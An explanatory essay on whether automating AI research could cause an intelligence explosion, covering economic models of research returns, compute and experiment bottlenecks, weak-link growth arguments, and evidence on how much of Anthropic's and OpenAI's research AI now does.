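They set r to 1, because both efficiency and research inputs have roughly tripled each year. They set the last term to 6.5, the number of points that models gain when the natural logarithm of training computing power rises by one. This is about 4.5 points per doubling of computing power, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The middle term therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

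Gaining one point takes about 15% more efficiency, which requires about 15% more research effort when r is 1. If a model that is one point better adds more than 15% to research effort, the next point takes less time than the last. If it adds less, the next point takes longer unless the company hires more people or buys more chips.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect from a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported from using Claude. Claude had gained 16 points since February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI sped up engineering at all. The sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point added about 9%. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold speed-up over those 16 points.

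The 9% is probably too high. It relies on engineers' reports about their own work, and the authors think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also covers only the engineers' tasks, while research needs computing power as well. If labour makes up a third of research input, making labour four times as productive raises total research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

The 15% could be wrong in either direction. If r were 1.9, as in the paper-count estimate for language models, the threshold would fall to 8%, and the reported speed-up would already exceed it. If r were 0.5, the threshold would be 31%. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 1.5-fold, for small models, to tenfold, and a higher estimate gives a higher r. Research inputs may also have started growing faster, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026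 that the share of its research computing power spent running AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the companies knows how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI assistants.

The authors expect the effect of each point to keep rising. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because GPT-2 could do almost none of their work. An average over 16 points doesn't show such a trend. If the first eight points had made engineers 1.3 times as productive and the next eight had tripled that, the total would still be about fourfold, but each of the later points would have added about 15%. So the calculation is fair evidence that AI progress was not self-sustaining on average in 2025 and early 2026, but weak evidence about 2027.

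### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Jones's equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research. No number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore divides research into tasks and lets AI improve in two ways. More capable AI can do a larger share of the tasks, and more efficient AI does more work per chip on the tasks it can already do.

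Suppose research has ten tasks, all equally necessary, and a company has 100 researchers, ten on each. If AI can do nine of the tasks, all 100 people can move to the tenth, so output can rise at most tenfold, however cheap AI becomes. Now suppose AI can do all ten tasks, but the company's chips can only run the equivalent of 100 researchers. The company then has twice the labour it had before, so output can only double. Sustained acceleration needs improvements in both efficiency and capability, each with its own version of r, and both values must be above 1. Efficiency returns are the number of times the supply of AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Capability returns are the number of times the ceiling set by the human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in effort.

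Tadepalli measures capability by the time horizon published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. For the leading models it has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli then estimated how research work divides between short and long tasks, and found that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Slightly less than half of the growth in time horizons came from better software, and the rest came from more computing power. Only the software part counts when the number of chips is fixed.

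| | Baseline | 95% range | Simulated draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

The ranges come from 200,000 simulations, each with a different combination of plausible inputs. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The simulations are more informative about which condition is likely to fail. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations.

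Capability returns pass the test fairly comfortably, but the estimate of how much work lies in long tasks comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Counting every task above one hour instead lowers the estimate of capability returns to about 1.4.

Whether the model produces an explosion depends most on how fast AI becomes more efficient at a fixed level of performance. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The model never produced an explosion in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli averaged four estimates of the rate and divided the result by the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. The last column shows what each estimate would imply by itself.

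| Evidence on efficiency | Gain per year | Weight | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed test score | 3.2-fold | one half | 1.36 |
| Computing power to train language models | 2.7-fold | one sixth | 1.15 |
| Computing power to train vision models | 2.5-fold | one sixth | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.1-fold | one sixth | 0.10 |

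Giving all four the same weight would lower efficiency returns from 1.07 to 0.92, enough to change the baseline result from an explosion to a slowdown. Unequal weights make sense because the cost of running models determines how many AI researchers a company can have, but the estimate for running costs covers only a few open models over about a year and a half. Epoch AI's figure, a 13-fold yearly fall in the cost of reaching a given score, would imply returns of about 3, but part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and from developers spending more on training to make models cheaper to run.

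Tadepalli's result is compatible with the finding that AI's help is still too weak, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback now, while Tadepalli calculates where research would end up if recent trends continued and AI took over nearly all the tasks. AI progress could fall short of Cunningham and colleagues' condition today and still satisfy Tadepalli's.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out two things that could change the answer. It treats AI that is better than any person at a task, such as choosing what to investigate, only as cheaper labour on that task, so it may underestimate the effect of superhuman judgement. It also includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not their experiments.

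### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers can have ideas faster than they can test them. If every new idea needs a large training run, a thousand times as many researchers on the same chips may achieve little more. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above 1, more of one can make up for a lack of the other.

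In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what each case implies. The table assumes that computing power has a weight of two-thirds in research and that AI multiplies research labour by 1,000.

| Elasticity of substitution | Increase in research effort | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | ideas get easier to find as AI improves |
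| 1 | 10-fold | r above 3 |
| 2.58 | about 170-fold | r above 1 |

When the elasticity is 1, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research effort only tenfold, the cube root of 1,000, so every estimate of r has to be divided by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.9 to 0.6. When the elasticity is below 1, fixed computing power eventually caps research effort, and AI progress accelerates only if discoveries make later ones easier. If they do, human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

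Two estimates of the elasticity are based on how OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to salaries. If a company shifts heavily towards the cheaper input, computing and labour are good substitutes. The first estimate, which used each company's total computing power, was 2.58, well above 1. The second used the number of near-full-scale experiments each company could run, because leading models have grown and a test on a small model may reveal little about a large one. That estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

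So the same data support either an explosion or a complete bottleneck, depending on whether research needs full-scale experiments. The data are also poor, with 27 observations from four companies. For research computing power, Whitfill and Wu had only a news report that OpenAI spent one-third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. That assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, which implies that OpenAI used about nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. The definitions may differ, but the gap is wide enough to make the one-third figure unreliable.

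Forethought replies that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, each of them could run experiments that once needed a data centre. This argument holds if the useful experiments stay the same size. If researchers always need to test ideas on something close to the best current model, the company will keep enlarging that model to use all the computing power it has, and researchers will not be able to run more of these tests.

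Extrapolating from small experiments would help more. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant advantage, even a thousandfold one, does not change the condition for an explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. That seems possible, since AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully, catch errors before running them and stop unpromising ones early. But nobody has measured how far such methods can reduce the computing power experiments require, so the need for experiments remains the most serious reason to doubt that r above 1 would be enough.

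### Gains that appear only at large scale

Growing computing power may also explain much of the past progress that economists credit to research. An earlier study estimated that language-model algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without them (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most of the inventions each saved less than half of the computing power, and all the tested inventions combined made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7 times, so the effects partly overlapped.

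The exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older one called the LSTM. Its advantage grew with scale, as an LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed 352-fold, a better balance between model size and training data 3.7-fold, and everything else about 2.6-fold.

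If they are right, much of the apparent progress came from using the same few inventions on more and more chips. They estimate that a developer whose computing power had stayed at its 2012 level would have gained less than 100-fold in efficiency, not 22,000-fold. Estimates of r that attribute the whole gain to researchers would then be too high for a world where the supply of chips is fixed. This is why the lowest estimate of efficiency progress in Tadepalli's calculation, which counts only the 2.6-fold gain, is so far below the others.

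The extrapolation is long, because the largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, a tiny fraction of a leading model's size. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to have more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the chips they had, as university researchers with small budgets already do. This is a reasonable objection to using the 2.6-fold figure as a forecast, but it doesn't support the higher estimates of r, because nobody knows how many such algorithms exist or how hard they are to find.

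### How many researchers can work at once

Jones's equation allows for duplicated work but sets no limit on how much extra researchers can speed up progress. If λ is 0.6, a million times as many researchers make progress about 4,000 times as fast. A doubling that took a year would then take about two hours, less time than many single experiments take.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that the tools available at any given time limit how many researchers can do useful work at once. Engineers can't double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to find, install and test improvements in sequence. Similarly, some steps in an AI training run must wait for earlier ones, and a million AI researchers would need ways to divide the work, learn from one another's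 results and avoid all trying the same thing.

The limit can rise as tools improve, and the outcome depends on how fast. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual condition on r still applies. If it rises more slowly than that but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation speeds up progress but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely. In Trammell's model, r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

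Automated researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know and share their results immediately. Trammell expects this to greatly increase the number that can usefully work together. But this is a one-time increase, and the number of automated researchers could keep growing after it. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred of them may explore fewer ideas than a few people who disagree.

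Economists have barely studied how fast this limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and recording when extra agents stop helping.

### Data and the easiest improvements

In a related experiment, METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small model called NanoGPT. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made almost no further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Early gains by human contributors cost more, at roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% of speed, but their returns diminished less. This suggests that AI may first use up the easy improvements and then slow down, though the experiment covers only one task and better agents may get further.

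A burst of progress could also end because AI speeds up only part of the work. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI cuts the cost of one to a hundredth, the total cost falls by only about half. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think growth spurts are likely, in which progress accelerates for a while until it is held back by the parts of the work that AI has not improved.

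Data could be the bottleneck in automated AI research. Some researchers argue that most algorithmic progress comes from better data, for example from removing low-quality text before training. That kind of filtering brings a gain only once, but training models further on tasks with checkable answers could bring gains for longer, especially if AI can write the tasks. The evidence is too thin to say whether data would stop an acceleration, but the risk is greater for skills that a computer can't easily check.

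### Waiting for the next model

Training a leading model can take months, and an improvement to the model helps with research only once the new model is ready. Ord calls this delay the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum above zero, progress can't become infinite in finite time. Forethought replies that developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a two-month run could take a third as long and still leave a tenfold gain for a better model. AI could also improve the tools around a model without retraining it.

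Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates whether AI progress accelerates from how fast it can accelerate. In the model, acceleration depends on the ratio of how much each improvement helps later research to how much harder it makes the next improvement. If the ratio is above 1, gains grow from one generation of AI to the next, and the length of a generation limits only how fast they grow. If the ratio is 2 and a new generation takes six months, the extra progress from an improvement can at most double every six months, even with unlimited research effort. Retraining time is therefore a weaker objection to acceleration than a shortage of computing power for experiments, but a strong objection to forecasts that the whole acceleration will happen within weeks.

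Fast progress does not show that the ratio is above 1, because adding chips and staff can also make progress fast. In Burtsev's model, measurements at a single company can be misleading too. Suppose each of two companies has a ratio of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other company's. Neither would accelerate alone, but the ratio for the two together is 1.1, so progress would accelerate as long as they kept learning from each other.

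## From faster AI research to faster economic growth

AI research could accelerate for years without raising GDP much. An AI model that needs half as many chips makes AI cheaper, but somebody still has to build the houses, test the medicines and look after the patients. Economists disagree about how much of this other work AI would have to take over before growth accelerated sharply. In one recent economic model, the threshold is about 13% of tasks, while in others growth stays ordinary until machines do nearly everything.

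### Feedback between fields of research

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, treat research as a network of fields in which progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software and better chips both make AI researchers cheaper to run, and those AI researchers can then work on software, chips or anything else. Higher output also pays for more research, which adds an economic feedback loop. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that its yearly rate keeps rising, if these loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

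The strength of each loop depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Davidson and colleagues use a β of about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy. So each doubling of efficiency makes the next improvement twice as hard in software, 15% harder in chips and more than eight times as hard in the economy.

Suppose AI does 20% of the research on chips. When chips become twice as good, the AI part of the work doubles, which raises total research effort by about 15% (2 to the power 0.2). The next improvement is also 15% harder, so progress continues at the same pace. If AI does more than 20% of the research, progress accelerates. In software, AI would have to do all the research just to keep the pace constant.

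When AI works in several fields, the loops add up. In a simplified form that ignores duplicated work, growth is explosive if

(AI's share of software research ÷ 1) + (AI's share of chip research ÷ 0.2) + (AI's share of other research ÷ 3.1) + (AI's share of production) > 1.

The last term is the economic loop. If machines do 10% of production, 10% more machines yield about 1% more output, which lets firms buy 1% more machines.

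| Where AI does a share f of the work | Sum of the loops | Threshold for f |
|---|---|---|
| Software research only | 1.0 × f | 100% |
| Chip research only | 5.0 × f | 20% |
| Software and chip research | 6.0 × f | 17% |
| All research and production | 7.3 × f | 14% |

Davidson and colleagues put the last threshold at about 13%, slightly below the result of this simplified sum. All the low thresholds depend on the figure for chips, which comes from decades of unusually steady progress. If chip research became harder and its β rose to 0.4, the last three thresholds would be 40%, 29% and 21%.

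Growth just above a threshold would also accelerate slowly. If AI did 21% of chip research and the first doubling took two years, each doubling would take only 0.7% less time than the last, and the mathematical singularity would be about 290 years away. If AI did 40%, it would be about 15 years away.

Davidson and colleagues' simulation, fitted to recent trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years if AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. In the simplified sum, software contributes 1.00, chips 0.25 and everything else 0.07, for a total of 1.32. Software alone is exactly at the threshold of 1, and most of the excess comes from the small amount of automation in chip research. If β for software were 1.5 instead of 1, the total would be 0.98 and there would be no explosion. That β corresponds to an r of 0.67, which is within Forethought's range of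 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. Because the simulation assumes full automation of software research, it does not predict when the six years would begin.

### Weak links

Adding up the loops in this way assumes that plenty of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Charles Jones, whose equation for ideas most of these models use, doubts this. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he points out that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

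Jones calls the slow tasks weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a model in which the elasticity of substitution between tasks is well below 1, so even an unlimited amount of one task can't replace another. The paper cites Young's estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour.

For example, an economy might have two tasks, designing and building, and 100 workers who can each produce one unit of either. If the elasticity is 0.5, output is 1 ÷ (1/designs + 1/buildings). With 50 people on each task, output is 25. If machines then take over designing, the designers either stay idle or become builders.

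| Designs produced by machines | Output with 50 builders | Output with 100 builders |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 33 |
| 500 | 45 | 83 |
| 5,000 | 49.5 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 50 | 100 |

By the time machines produce 5,000 designs, output has risen about fourfold, mostly because people moved to building, the task that machines can't do. Making the machines a hundred times as productive after that adds almost nothing, and output grows only as fast as people get better at building.

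Under the same formula, automation could also overcome the limits set by the weak links. Suppose the economy has many equally important tasks, machines do some of them in practically unlimited amounts, and workers spread out over the rest. Each time the share of tasks left to people halves, output quadruples, because there are half as many slow tasks and twice as many people on each.

| Share of tasks left to people | Output |
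|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 4 |
| 25% | 16 |
| 10% | 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 |

If that share halves every 50 years, output grows by 2.8% a year. If it halves every ten years, output grows by 15% a year, although the economy has weak links throughout. Davidson and colleagues likewise reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. Jones accepts that growth may well accelerate, but expects the large gains to come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. So the two sides disagree mainly about how fast automation will spread. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, an earlier paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasised bottlenecks but found that explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated both production and research.

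Jones and Tonetti studied how fast automation has spread in US industries since 1950. They found that machines have improved at individual tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Firms automate a task when the machine and the worker cost the same, so the gain comes only afterwards, as the machine keeps improving. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. These results support the idea that spreading automation to new tasks matters more than improving it where it already exists. But Jones and Tonetti got their data on which tasks industries automated by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

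They then ran two simulations of the future. If AI continues the historical pattern of US business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. They call these numbers preliminary. Growth accelerates in both simulations because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. But even the extreme one takes more than 30 years, compared with six for Davidson and colleagues, partly because Davidson and colleagues start with software research already fully automated.

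Anton Korinek, one of the economists behind the six-year result, also worked with Jones and others on *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), a set of forecasts for the AI company Anthropic's Anthropic Institute. The paper gives three scenarios for 2026 to 2030. In the mildest, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030.

### Machines that build machines

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of economic models, finds that automating production is a more reliable route to fast growth than automating research. At present, a factory owner who buys more machines also needs people to run them. If machines could do every job, including building more machines, the owner could keep adding machines without hiring more people. If 100 machines can build 30 more in a year, after replacing the ones that wear out, output grows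 by 30% a year without any new ideas. If research also improves the machines, so that 100 of them can build 40 and later 50 a year, growth becomes explosive. Automating research alone is less certain to have this effect, because research may run into limits of its own.

Natural resources would slow this growth, but perhaps not by much. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, long-run growth equals TFP growth divided by the share of income that goes to everything except machines. If TFP grows by 1% a year and a third of all income goes to machines, the economy grows by 1.5% a year. If machines replace all labour, only land remains scarce, and 5% of income goes to land, the economy grows by 20% a year. This would not count as explosive growth because the rate would be constant, but the economy would double in less than four years. Trammell and Korinek estimate that natural resources now account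 for less than 5% of income, and they see no clear rise in that share.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse estimate how quickly such an economy could expand. They suppose that an automated factory needs two years to build another and that three-quarters of factories are doing so at any time. The number of factories then doubles about every two and a half years. They also consider a $100,000 robot that replaces a worker earning $50,000 a year and works five times as many hours. After running costs, the robot would pay for itself in less than six months.

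The second estimate values the robot's work at today's wages. As robots multiplied, the price of that work would fall and each robot would take longer to pay for itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect a fairly gradual start, since people would have to build the first capable robots. They compared the dexterity of the general-purpose robots of early 2025 to that of a very drunk person. Such an economy therefore depends on progress in robotics, which better AI software can speed up but can't achieve alone.

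Fast growth might not raise wages. In Trammell and Korinek's models, labour's share of income falls towards zero once machines can replace people, but wages may rise or fall. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) find that wages can keep rising forever if automation is slow enough, but collapse if machines eventually do every task.

### Fast progress in work that computers can check

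An AI can improve itself without being good at much else. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow abilities feed back into AI research. An AI can practise making programs faster millions of times because a computer can check each attempt within minutes, but there is no such quick, automatic check for whether a hospital's reorganisation has worked.

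Narrow abilities could therefore accelerate while broad ones barely improve. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles after 12 months, then after another six, four and three. The first doubling makes AI 20% better at ordinary office work, the second 10%, the third 5%, and so on. Efficiency grows ever faster, but ability at office work never rises by more than about 46% in total. Cunningham and colleagues include a term for this in their condition for acceleration. The term measures whether each gain in efficiency adds more or less to broad ability than the last.

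They think this kind of lopsided acceleration, concentrated in software, games, mathematics and similar fields, is more likely in the near term than a general one. Progress in those fields has economic value, but the weak-links argument implies that this value is limited. Software makes up roughly 2% of US GDP, and if everything else stayed the same, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%.

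Narrow progress could still spread. An AI working only to improve its test scores might discover how to learn from a few examples, or how to keep learning on the job, and either would help it with almost any kind of work. Progress could also spread through revenue, because sales of coding tools pay for chips that make the next model better at other things too. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is already active inside AI companies, even though AI has had little effect on GDP. But investors still fund most of the companies' spending, so the loop depends on their confidence as well as on sales.

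Chips also need buildings, power and planning permission, and better algorithms don't speed up planning disputes. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 US data-centre projects, according to a report in *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in ten years even if AI research never becomes self-sustaining. Their argument relies on the number of AIs that could do research. The human research workforce grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the number of AIs of a given ability that the same computing power could run was growing tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run them was growing 2.5-fold. Together, these trends give 25-fold growth a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this 600 times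 as fast as human growth, because they compare 2,400% with 4%. At these rates, the AI workforce would double about 80 times as often as the human one.

Their conservative scenario is much slower. It begins when AI contributes as much to research as people do, and assumes that companies can no longer enlarge their training runs. Each year, efficiency then improves 2.5-fold and the computing power for running AI doubles, so AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade.

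To find out how much is needed, they apply Jones's equation to the whole economy, with λ at 0.75 for duplicated work and β at 2.4. The steady growth rate of TFP is λ/β times the growth rate of research effort, and 0.75/2.4 × 4% is 1.25% a year. To make progress ten times as fast, research effort first has to jump 21.5-fold, which is 10 to the power 1/0.75. It then has to grow by 40% a year instead of 4%, because ideas also get harder to find ten times as fast. Over ten years that comes to

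21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620.

A ten-million-fold increase is far larger than this. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that it would bring more than 300 years of progress in the decade.

Research also needs laboratories. If thinking has a weight of 70% in research and the supply of laboratories stays fixed, the amount of thinking has to jump about 80-fold at first and then grow 57% a year, for a total increase of about 7,000-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse round their allowance for such delays up to 10,000-fold. They then compare it with a ten billion-fold increase in AI research effort, but their own conservative scenario gives only a ten million-fold increase, which is still a thousand times the required increase.

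This margin again depends on assuming that more thinking can always make up for a lack of experiments. Philip Trammell suggested a less favourable version to MacAskill and Moorhouse, in which AI takes on the work that many researchers can share, and progress increasingly has to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. Each tenfold increase in researchers then adds the same fixed amount to the growth rate. A ten million-fold increase raises TFP growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, but only by the end of the decade. Growth averages about 10.6% over the ten years, or seven times the normal rate, which gives 70 years of progress instead of 100, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that with this assumption their case "no longer seems clear".

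They reply that AI would use scarce laboratories much better. It could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human work on choosing and analysing the most useful experiments, reuse old data, and replace some experiments with simulations. They also note that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could make up for slow fields such as drug development. The first point is good, though nobody knows how large the gain would be. The second matters less for the economy, since a century of progress in mathematics would not replace a century of progress in medicine, farming and transport.

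MacAskill and Moorhouse deliberately avoid turning their claim into a GDP forecast. Farming became far more productive during the 20th century, which is partly why it now makes up less than 1% of US GDP. AI could likewise make the products of research-heavy industries so cheap that those industries shrink as a share of the economy. A century of technological progress in a decade is plausible if AI can do nearly all of researchers' thinking, but it could come with much less than a century's worth of economic growth.

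### Signs of an approaching explosion

If machines were starting to replace labour throughout the economy, ordinary statistics should show it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus tested for this by checking, among other things, whether productivity growth was speeding up and whether a growing share of income was going to the owners of capital. Capital's share had risen slowly, but productivity growth had not accelerated, and most of the other tests were negative too. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near.

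Newer figures give little reason to change that conclusion. US productivity growth has slowed since 2024, although businesses are using more AI. According to Trammell and Korinek, the evidence still puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 1 or below, but growth driven by machines alone requires it to be above 1. However, Furman found spending on data centres well above its earlier trend, which points the other way.

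These tests can't give much warning of an explosion, though. In the example with many tasks, output rises 16-fold as machines take over the first 75% of tasks, then another 625-fold as they take over the next 24%. The years before an explosion could therefore look fairly normal. The elasticity could also change quickly, because the estimates are based on the machines of past decades, and a robot that can do any job would replace labour far more easily than a loom or a spreadsheet does.

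The AI researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a simpler sign, which MacAskill and Moorhouse cite. In what Christiano calls a slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the present rate, so it would be hard to miss. In a fast takeoff, output would double in one year without that earlier warning.

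## How much AI research AI now does

If AI were taking over AI research, the first signs would appear inside AI companies, well before they appeared in GDP. By autumn 2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code and leading about a quarter of its research and development (R&D), and the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. People still set the goals and took some part in the work in every area Anthropic measured.

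### Code written and tasks led

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. Executives had publicly estimated 90% or more because they also counted scripts and experimental code. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said only that Claude wrote a "large majority" of its merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

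The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Reviewing all this code has also become a bottleneck for engineers.

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The figure is a share of work, not of code, and uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint also reports that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic's own models rated the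 work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work carries risk and that there is no standard method.

OpenAI's best-known figure is that the share of its research computing power used for coding by AI rose 100-fold in six months. A share cannot exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It could have risen from 0.1% to 10% or from 0.01% to 1%, which would mean very different things for OpenAI's research. The rise shows that OpenAI found this use of its chips increasingly worthwhile, but it measures an input, not how much research resulted.

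None of these figures measures the speed of research. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of staff time, 40 of them spent writing code. If AI writes 90% of the code and nobody has to check it, the project takes 64 hours, which is about 1.6 times as fast. If checking takes 16 hours, the speed-up falls to 1.25 times. If the project also has to wait 100 hours for experiments to run, with or without AI, the speed-up falls to about 1.1 times.

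The share of tasks that AI leads can mislead in a similar way, because AI also takes on work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. If a laboratory's staff complete 100 tasks a week and AI adds 35 minor ones, AI leads 26% of the work, but the original 100 tasks don't get done any sooner.

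### What staff report and what trials find

Researchers can ask people how much faster AI makes them, or measure it. The answers have differed widely.

| Evidence | Date | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's randomised trial | early 2025 | Time experienced developers took on real tasks | 19% longer with AI |
| METR's survey of technical workers | early 2026 | Self-reported productivity | 1.4 to 2 times |
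| Anthropic's poll of research staff | March 2026 | Self-reported output, compared with having no AI | 4 times |
| Informal polls at Anthropic | October 2026 | Self-reported productivity with the best internal model | about 12 times |

In METR's trial, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers took longer with AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial tested early-2025 tools on projects the developers already knew very well, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps in late 2026. The more lasting lesson is that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

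METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) gave newer data on developers' speed. By then many developers did not want to work without AI, even for a study, so METR's follow-up missed some of the tasks on which AI helps most. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than a year earlier, but could not reliably say by how much. This problem will get worse as AI improves, because the people who gain most from it will be the least willing to give it up for half their tasks. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues said they still lacked a randomised trial measuring how much productivity rises when models become more capable.

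The fourfold figure is the median answer of 130 people in Anthropic's research teams. They answered about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work like the 800 fixes. Anthropic still expects the true gain to be somewhat lower, partly because METR's research shows that developers overestimate such gains. METR (2026) criticised the use of a staff survey in one of Anthropic's earlier risk reports, citing the sample size and the coarseness and framing of the questions.

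The twelvefold figure comes from quick Slack polls, and METR considers it very weak evidence. It is about double what staff reported for an earlier model a few months before. The figure itself deserves little trust, but the rise probably means that newer models help more, since the same people are likely to exaggerate by similar amounts each time.

### How fast the models are improving

The best evidence on the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks interviewing Anthropic's staff and examining its data, including test scores for unreleased models. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using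 AI to speed up its own development?*.

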